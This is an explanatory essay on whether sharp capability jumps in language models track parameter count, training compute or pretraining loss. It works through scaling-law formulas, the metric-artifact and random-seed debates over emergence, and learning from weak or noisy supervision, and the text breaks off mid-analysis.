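# Do sharp capability jumps in language models depend on parameter count or training compute? The case of learning from weak supervision

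## What do parameter count, training compute and emergence mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by using more weights in the network, more training text and more computation during training. Most of the improvement was gradual, but some abilities seemed to be missing in small models and present in large ones, with little in between. Researchers called these abilities emergent. One candidate is the ability to learn well from weak supervision, meaning labels that are wrong, scarce or missing. It is hard to tell whether such a jump depends on the size of the network or the amount of training computation, because developers have usually increased both together.

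### Size, text and arithmetic

Parameter count, or model size, is the number of trained weights in a model, usually written N. Papers differ slightly in which weights they count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left out the weights that turn words into vectors because the trends were cleaner without them.

D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It counts every token the model processes, so a passage shown twice counts twice, as Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

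Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary model it follows almost entirely from the other two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N for this "forward pass", which ends in a prediction. Training then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, 4N. An appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this is because the pass needs derivatives for both the weights and the inputs. Together the two passes take about 6N operations per token, or about 6ND for D tokens.

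Training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × (6.7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11), or about 1.2 × 10^22, FLOP of compute.

The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the text, but it is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The short formula yields 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count yields 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

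A model with fewer parameters can use more training compute than a larger one if it trains on enough additional tokens. The European Commission (2025), whose AI Act uses compute thresholds, gives examples in its guidelines for model providers. A language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The first model has less than a sixth of the parameters but used 1.7 times the compute.

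Mixture-of-experts models also loosen the link between parameter count and training compute. An ordinary, "dense" model uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore mean either its total parameters or the ones it uses on each token (the "active" parameters). Compute depends on the active parameters, so Erben and colleagues put only those into the formula. For example, a model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens, the same as a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

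### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in general text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and one gives zero. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

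Loss falls smoothly as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data is plentiful, doubling the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95, with the trend holding over six orders of magnitude in size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

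L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully foresee what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by the finite amount of training, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are positive constants estimated from the training runs.

Because the terms are added together, training on more text does not reduce the second term. A model of fixed size can approach a loss of E + A/N^α but never get below it, however long it trains. Zhao and Ren plot an example from Pythia, a family of public models. On a word-prediction test, the small models level off as they train on more tokens, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving. A small model with a lot of training can still reach the same loss as a larger model with less training,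 provided that loss is above the small model's limit.

Under the formula, if C is fixed, a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens. Researchers call the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss compute-optimal. It lies somewhere between a huge network trained on little text and a tiny one trained on a great deal. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

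### Emergent abilities

Some abilities appear to improve abruptly with scale even when loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected such cases and defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. On a graph against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, which extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Some researchers argue that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Other definitions have followed, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the 2022 definition remains the most used.

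Arithmetic was among the clearest cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero until they reached 68 billion. In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed this test, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

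Wei and colleagues extended the term "emergence" to techniques that don't help, or do harm, until the model is large enough. In one early experiment, fine-tuning on instructions (further training on tasks phrased as requests) made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but improved models with roughly 100 billion. This sense of the term is closer to the case of learning from bad labels, where a kind of training may or may not start to help as models grow.

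According to "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", better data, architectures or training could lower the thresholds at which abilities emerge. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better than chance, despite using less training compute than either. The paper's possible explanations include PaLM's training text, which contained more code and more languages, and some features of its architecture. Nobody had tested the differences one at a time, because doing so would have required too much compute. Instruction-following also appeared first in larger models, but another group soon obtained similar behaviour in a model with 11 billion parameters.

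They were equally cautious about the word "scale", which covers at least compute, parameter count and the amount of training data. None of these fully captures scale on its own, and they advised treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

### Why size and compute coincide within a model family

The list of models in Wei and colleagues' paper shows how correlated parameter count and training compute are. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from Wei and colleagues, and the last column is training compute divided by parameter count.

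| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (C), FLOP | C ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 125 million | 300 billion | 2.25 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 2.38 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 300 billion | 1.20 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
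| PaLM | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.74 × 10^22 | 4.7 × 10^12 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^12 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^12 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^12 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^12 |

With D fixed at 300 billion, the formula for compute becomes C ≈ 1.8 × 10^12 × N. On the logarithmic axes these graphs use, multiplying by a constant shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. "Arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters" and "arithmetic appears at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP" are therefore the same observation in different units, and no statistical method applied to the GPT-3 family can show which quantity matters. This is why Wei and colleagues got curves of similar shape when they plotted their results against each quantity.

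Switching to loss does not help, because when D is constant, the third term of the loss formula is constant too, and loss also depends only on N.

The GPT-3 family has no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an ability that "emerges at 175 billion" could have its threshold anywhere in that thirteenfold range.

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues and the example of GPT-3, spending extra compute mostly on larger networks and keeping to roughly 300 billion training tokens. LaMDA is a partial exception. Its models were trained on between 132 and 674 billion tokens, but compute still rises at eleven of the twelve steps up in size. Comparing models from different families breaks the proportion between parameter count and compute, but it also changes the training text and often the architecture.

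We could separate the effects of parameter count and training compute by comparing models of one size trained for different lengths of time, or models of different sizes trained with equal compute, with everything else kept the same. Gopher and Chinchilla come close to allowing the second comparison, since they used nearly the same compute and differ fourfold in size.

### Weak supervision

Weak supervision is training with a signal that is partly wrong, very sparse, or produced without knowledge of the right answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term mainly for unreliable labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies all three forms in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model writes solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with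 a stored correct one, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely.

Each form of weakness impairs a different part of this procedure. There may be few examples, as when Rahman and colleagues used only eight training problems, compared with 2,048 in their larger runs. The stored answers may also be wrong. The noise rate γ is the fraction of problems with a wrong stored answer. To create this noise, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. At γ = 0.7, seven in ten problems therefore reward a mistake the model was already inclined to make, which is worse than rewarding a random one. Finally, there may be no stored answers. The reward then has to come from the model's own output, for instance from whether a solution agrees with the majority of the model's other attempts, or from how confident the model is. Either method gives full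 reward to a model that is consistently and confidently wrong.

Weak supervision matters for more than saving money on labels. People now steer models largely by rating their behaviour, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted, so any training signal based on that review would be weak in the sense above. Since they had no superhuman models to experiment on, they used an analogous setup in which a small model labels the data and a larger model trains on those labels. They tested whether the larger model merely copies its teacher's errors or ends up better than its teacher, and named the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization. They thought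 it might happen because a strong model may already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, in which case the labels need only draw it out.

If this tolerance of bad labels grows smoothly, developers can measure it on today's models and project the trend. If it appears suddenly at a threshold, they can't infer much about large models from failures in small ones, and they need to know whether the threshold is in parameter count or training compute. Enough extra training would make a small model tolerant if the threshold is in compute, but not if it is in parameter count.

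Model names in such experiments can show parameter count without showing training compute. Rahman and colleagues compare, among others, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, with Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta pretrained on 9 trillion. By the 6ND formula, each took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, although the Llama model has twice as many parameters. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is the same size as the Llama model but took twice the compute. The two companies also used different training text, so any difference in how these models cope with weak supervision could come from the text as easily as from size or compute.

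## Are the sharp jumps real?

We should check that a jump is real before asking whether parameter count or training compute causes it. A gradual improvement can look sudden if the test gives credit only for perfect answers, if the tested models are far apart in size, or if researchers train only one model of each size and some happen to turn out unusually well. All three problems have affected published results. All-or-nothing scoring explains most of the well-known jumps in arithmetic. But some jumps still appear under other scoring methods, and the clearest of these happen during the training of a single model.

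### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the fact that loss falls smoothly as models grow, which means that the probability of the right token rises smoothly too. But an arithmetic test usually needs several tokens in a row to be right, and it gives nothing for a near miss. If a model gets each of r steps right with probability q, it gets all of them right with probability

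P = q^r

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right (q) | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column is the "exact match" score. If a model's per-step reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, its score rises from 11% to 60%. The same gain from 0.50 to 0.65 raises the score only from 0.1% to 1.3%, so on a graph the model seems not to have improved. The last column, by contrast, falls steadily as q rises. Zhao and Ren give the slope of the exact-match curve as r × q^(r−1). With ten steps (r = 10), one extra percentage point of per-step reliability adds about 0.02 points to exact match when q is 0.50, and 6.3 points when q is 0.95.

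The formula treats the steps as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true of language models. Zhao and Ren reach the same formula without that assumption, by defining q as the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier ones were right.

The threshold therefore depends on how many steps the task has. Suppose we say an ability has appeared once exact match reaches 10%. A five-step task reaches that level at a per-step accuracy of q = 0.63, a ten-step task at 0.79 and a twenty-step task at 0.89, so the same series of models would acquire "arithmetic" at three different sizes.

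Small tests make this worse. A model with q = 0.50 solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

Multiple-choice questions need only one step, but their usual score can also jump suddenly. The model scores 1 if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0.

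Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered publicly. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by accuracy, the familiar jump appeared for answers four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, the curve was smooth. They also generated a larger set of test questions, on which every model was above chance even on accuracy, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

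They found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Only four of its 39 preferred metrics showed any of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of those jumps. This count is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because different metrics often go with different tasks. BIG-Bench also has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, so a few of the tens of thousands of combinations would look like jumps by chance.

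Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in small networks that classify images of handwritten digits, where nobody had reported emergent abilities before. These networks improve smoothly as they grow. When the researchers counted a success only if a network classified every image in a set of up to ten correctly, the improvement appeared sudden.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

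Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the claimed emergent abilities of language models are products of the analysis, but they did not conclude that models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores stayed near chance up to about 27 billion parameters, and looked at the loss on the correct answers instead. The loss was already falling in that range, so the small models were improving even though their scores didn't show it, which supports the scoring explanation. But on the three tasks that call for a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where the score rose sharply.

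On the three multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities that the models gave to right and wrong options. Among the smaller models, both probabilities rose or fell together as scale increased. They separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially. Below that scale, larger models gave less extreme probabilities but were no better at telling a right option from a wrong one. One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

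Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit for nearly correct text, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and still found the jumps. I don't put much weight on this, because Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE change sharply with small changes in the error rate.

The better reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the Brier score, which they used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks, can improve a lot before a model has learned anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) made this point. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave to the options and the correct values, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

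They compare two imaginary models on a test with four options, each correct equally often. The first always gives option A a probability of 1. Its Brier score is 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The second gives every option a probability of 0.25, so its score is always 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Neither model uses the question, yet the second has half the Brier score of the first. On such a test only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, so a smooth decline from 1.5 to 0.75 is not evidence that ability is growing gradually.

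Du and colleagues then reread the published LaMDA curves with this in mind. They assumed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The LaMDA result depends on that assumption, but Du and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained themselves. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score stayed no better than guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about the same value for all three.

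They raise a similar objection to studies that track only the probability of the right option. That probability can rise while the probabilities of the wrong options, written out as text, rise just as much. A fair continuous score has to measure whether the model distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones.

The scoring argument holds for GPT-3's arithmetic but not for at least some multiple-choice tests. On those tests, performance stays flat at the guessing level and then starts to climb. On MMLU, Du and colleagues found that accuracy climbed gradually once it rose above 25%, the guessing level. This pattern meets the definition of an emergent ability, because nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve, but it does not mean that a slightly larger model is suddenly far better.

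In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, all-or-nothing scoring affects training as well as measurement, because the score is also the training signal. On a ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right with probability q = 0.80 earns a reward on about one attempt in nine, while a model with q = 0.50 earns one on about one attempt in a thousand and so has almost nothing to learn from. Smooth variation in reliability before training could therefore produce large, real differences afterwards.

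### Gaps between model sizes

At least one other model family has a wider gap in parameter count than GPT-3, whose gap leaves some thresholds uncertain by a factor of 13. The table shows each family's widest gap above one billion parameters, calculated from the model list in Wei and colleagues' paper.

| Family | Widest step (parameters) | Factor in parameter count | Factor in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
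| GPT-3 | 13 billion to 175 billion | 13 | 14 |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion to 280 billion | 39 | 43 |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion to 70 billion | 10 | 66 |
| PaLM | 62 billion to 540 billion | 9 | 9 |
| LaMDA | 8.6 billion to 29 billion | 3.4 | 3.4 |

An ability that "emerges at 280 billion parameters" in Gopher may have a threshold of 8 billion. Chinchilla's threshold on MMLU is known to within a factor of 10 in parameter count but only a factor of 66 in training compute, because its developers trained the 7.1-billion-parameter model on far fewer tokens than the 70-billion-parameter one.

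This affects a good part of the reported jumps. Apart from the BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues list 22 abilities with the scale at which each appeared. For eight of them, that scale is the largest GPT-3 or the largest Gopher model, the two models just above the widest gaps in the table. These eight include GPT-3's addition of four- and five-digit numbers, Gopher's truthfulness on a test built from common misconceptions, and both families' scores on MMLU.

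A gap between the model sizes tested also makes improvement look more sudden. If per-step reliability on a ten-step task is 0.80 at 13 billion parameters and 0.95 at 175 billion, exact match jumps from 11% to 60% with nothing in between. A model with 48 billion parameters is halfway between those sizes on a logarithmic axis. If its reliability were also halfway, at 0.875, its exact match would be 26%, and the increase would look gradual.

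Schaeffer and colleagues name the shortage of large models as a third cause of apparent jumps, after the choice of metric and small tests. That shortage is also a reason for caution about apparent smoothness. The four GPT-3 models they queried had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the upper end of their smooth curve spans a 26-fold gap in size.

Gaps between model sizes cannot fully explain the jumps, because some occur between models that are close in size. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic came between its 6.7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, a factor of two, and LaMDA's came within a factor of 2.4. The arithmetic test gives credit only for exact matches, which can explain why the jumps are so steep. The main effect of the gaps is to hide where a threshold lies, and therefore whether two model families with different amounts of training have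 the same one.

### Luck in single training runs

Training a large model is expensive, so most curves of this kind use one run per size. The random seed determines each run's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard (2026) tested how much of a jump could come from this randomness. They trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the seed.

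Their main experiments used two artificial tasks. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers, writing the answer from the last digit backwards, with markers that help it line up the digits. For counting, the models trained on examples of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60. For addition, the corresponding lengths were 35 and 40. The researchers varied the number of layers and the width separately, and trained each size with 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

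At many model sizes, the results were bimodal, meaning that some runs handled the longer problems well, others failed, and few fell in between. The shape of a curve drawn through one run per size therefore depends on which cluster each run lands in. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped from poor results to good ones just past a certain size, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. All of these runs used the same data and settings.

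However, Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each point on the curve for a single seed, such as seed 93, is therefore a separate random draw, as in the published curves for large models.

Hundreds of runs are enough to show the whole distribution of results. On addition, the most common score jumped sharply at a certain model size, much like a published emergent ability. The average score rose more smoothly, as did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the long problems right and the average score among those runs. Most of the apparent jump came from a gradual change in the odds that a run would succeed.

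One change was truly sudden. No run succeeded in the smallest addition models, but once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, a separate cluster of successful runs appeared. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded, so somebody with a single run per size would probably have put the threshold too high. In the counting task, models with one layer were nearly perfect on problems of the length they were trained on, but failed on long problems at every width tested. Since widening a network also adds parameters, these models lacked depth rather than parameters in general.

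Luck can even make larger models look worse. When the researchers widened the counting models, average accuracy fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, and only the share of runs that succeeded dipped.

The scoring method doesn't explain the clusters. When the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token in each answer, the two clusters remained.

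They then tested real language models. Training dozens from scratch would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because the models did not answer in the required form. With 10%, some runs scored near zero and the rest scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The version with 1.5 billion parameters also consistently scored at least 25% when trained with 10% MMLU questions.

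The loss on the MMLU questions was also bimodal, while the ordinary training loss across the same 80 runs had a single smooth peak. So models can be about equally good at predicting text in general and still differ completely on a particular task. I would be careful about extending this to knowledge or reasoning, because the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

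In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The second rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models were more consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on the seed.

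In their survey of the debate, Berti and colleagues likewise count these clusters among the discontinuities that remain after a change of metric. But none of the experiments separates size from compute. In the artificial tasks, the limit on training steps was the same for every size, so a larger network could use more compute. In the Qwen experiments, the researchers trained the smaller model for two passes through the data and the larger one for five.

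### The moment an ability appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how Pythia models changed during training. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. The models they studied have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run lasts 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of the run.

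For each ability, they wrote one prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. They counted the ability as present if, at the end of training, the model's most likely next token was the correct one. When the ability was present, they searched for the first checkpoint that gave the correct answer and placed the step of emergence midway between that checkpoint and the previous one. The search relies on a model keeping the ability once it has gained it, and they checked that this held.

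All ten seeds learned to copy at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only some did at the smaller sizes. The larger models also learned earlier on average, although the training step at which they learned varied a great deal between seeds of the same size. Baherwani and colleagues saw the same general trend in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The last task is harder, and at around 124 million parameters most seeds often lack the ability to do it.

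Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for most of training and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous score, so this jump isn't caused by scoring answers as only right or wrong.

They traced the jump to attention. Each of a model's attention heads spreads its weight over the earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads in the copying task spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated its weight on the token just before the current one, and another concentrated on the place in the text that the model had to copy from.

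To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that could do the task and recorded its attention patterns. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, forcing one head at a time to use the later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. No single head was enough, but transplanting the patterns of up to 16 of the most effective heads together restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint could do the task.

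The transplant is good causal evidence that attention was the bottleneck over a short stretch of training. It goes back only one checkpoint, so it shows that the rest of the network was nearly ready shortly before the jump, but not how long that had been true.

The researchers also used artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, a model read a row of 16 random bits and computed each bit of a second row from three bits of the first. Its loss dropped suddenly each time it found the three source bits for another output bit. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct sources, the plateaus between drops disappeared and the model learned almost at once. Longer inputs made the sources harder to find. In a second task, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps once each row had 512 cells, but they learned immediately with the same help.

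More heads made learning faster in both tasks. In the bit task, this held even when the researchers split a fixed-width network into more, smaller heads, which doesn't change its parameter count. Extra layers made that task harder. Networks with one layer solved it reliably, but those with eight or twelve did not solve it in 10,000 steps. The effect of adding parameters therefore depends on where they go. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so more heads are more likely to find one. If they are right, a larger model would raise the odds of success by making more attempts per step, and a longer run would raise them by adding steps.

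The models in this study are tiny by current standards, and the abilities are basic. Each result comes from a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different training steps, so a benchmark that averages hundreds of questions would show a more gradual rise in the same run.

### A jump in one run and a trend across sizes

"The ability appears suddenly" can therefore describe two different curves. The first plots a single model's performance against training steps, and in Baherwani and colleagues' tasks it changes abruptly. The second compares finished models of different sizes. It shows the probability that a run makes its jump before training ends, which Zhao and colleagues found mostly rises gradually.

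With one run per size, the second curve looks as sharp as the first. Suppose the chance of success rises evenly across five increasing sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If we train one model of each size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single clean break, with only failures below it and only successes above. The break could fall between any two neighboring sizes. In most of the remaining cases, a smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails.

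The term "threshold size" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds or the size at which most runs do, and the two were far apart in Zhao and colleagues' addition task. The smaller size is the better candidate for a real limit on what a network can learn. The larger one depends on how long the runs last, since a model that fails might have made the jump with more training.

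The Pythia results don't settle whether size or compute matters, because every model trained for the same number of steps and larger models use more compute per step. The model with 410 million parameters used about 2.6 times as much compute as the one with 160 million, both per step and in total. Even if the larger model learned earlier, it would have needed less compute only if it learned in fewer than 39% of the steps the smaller one took.

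## What does each explanation predict?

A real jump could depend on parameter count, training compute, pretraining loss, the content of the training text, or chance. These explanations predict different things about which models should behave alike and whether more training would help a small model that lacks the ability.

| The jump depends on | Models that should behave alike | Effect of more training on a small model |
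|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Those of equal size | None |
| Training compute | Those with equal compute | Always enough in the end |
| Pretraining loss | Those with equal loss on the same text | Enough, unless the model is too small ever to reach the loss |
| Data content | Those trained on similar text | Depends on what the text contains |
| Chance | None for certain, even with identical settings | Better odds |

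Loss depends on both parameter count and the number of training tokens, so a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in compute or in parameter count, depending on which models researchers train.

### The size–token plane

Each model is a point on a log-log plot, with parameter count N on the horizontal axis and training tokens D on the vertical axis. The GPT-3 models form a horizontal row because they were all trained on 300 billion tokens. A threshold is a boundary on this plot, and the models with the ability lie above it or to its right.

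If the threshold is in parameter count, the boundary is a vertical line. If it is in compute, the boundary is the curve ND = constant, which is a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees on logarithmic axes, so a model half the size needs twice the tokens to reach it.

For a threshold in loss, the boundary joins all the points with the same loss, L*. Rearranging the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives the tokens that a model of size N needs:

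D = (B / (L* − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

As N shrinks, A/N^α takes up more of the gap between L* and E. The denominator approaches zero, so the required tokens grow without limit and the curve approaches a vertical line. As N grows, A/N^α nearly vanishes and the curve flattens towards a horizontal line. Below that line, there is too little text for a model of any size to reach L*.

A horizontal row of models crosses all three boundaries, once each, so telling them apart takes models that lie off the row.

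### The size floor

The vertical part of the loss curve marks the size floor, the smallest parameter count that could reach L* with unlimited data. Setting the lowest loss that a model can approach, E + A/N^α, equal to L* and solving for N gives

N_min = (A / (L* − E))^(1/α)

The floor is sensitive to the loss L*. With α = 0.34, halving the gap between L* and E raises the floor nearly eightfold.

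The floor is easier to interpret next to the size that reaches L* most cheaply. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the loss in proportion to α × A/N^α, and the missing tokens raise it in proportion to β × B/D^β. At the best size these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Zhao and Ren show that each compute budget has exactly one such point. There, B/D^β equals α/β times A/N^α, so the excess loss, the part above E, is

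L* − E = (1 + α/β) × A/N_opt^α

A model at the floor has the same excess loss, but all of it comes from the size term, so L* − E = A/N_min^α. Combining the two equations gives

N_min / N_opt = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

A, B, E and L* cancel, so the floor is the same fraction of the compute-optimal size for every loss threshold. With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this fraction is 9.7%. A model smaller than about a tenth of the compute-optimal size for a given loss cannot reach that loss, however long it trains. In *Go smol or go home*, de Vries (2023) worked out that the whole trade-off between size and compute is also the same at every budget.

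*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to compare a small model with a larger, compute-optimal one. It calls the difference between them "learnable via data scaling" if the small model would catch up given unlimited text, and learnable only "via model scaling" if it would not.

### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

Suppose an ability appears when loss falls to 2.2. Du and colleagues found that their models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about this loss. They used different text and a different tokenizer, so 2.2 is only an illustration here.

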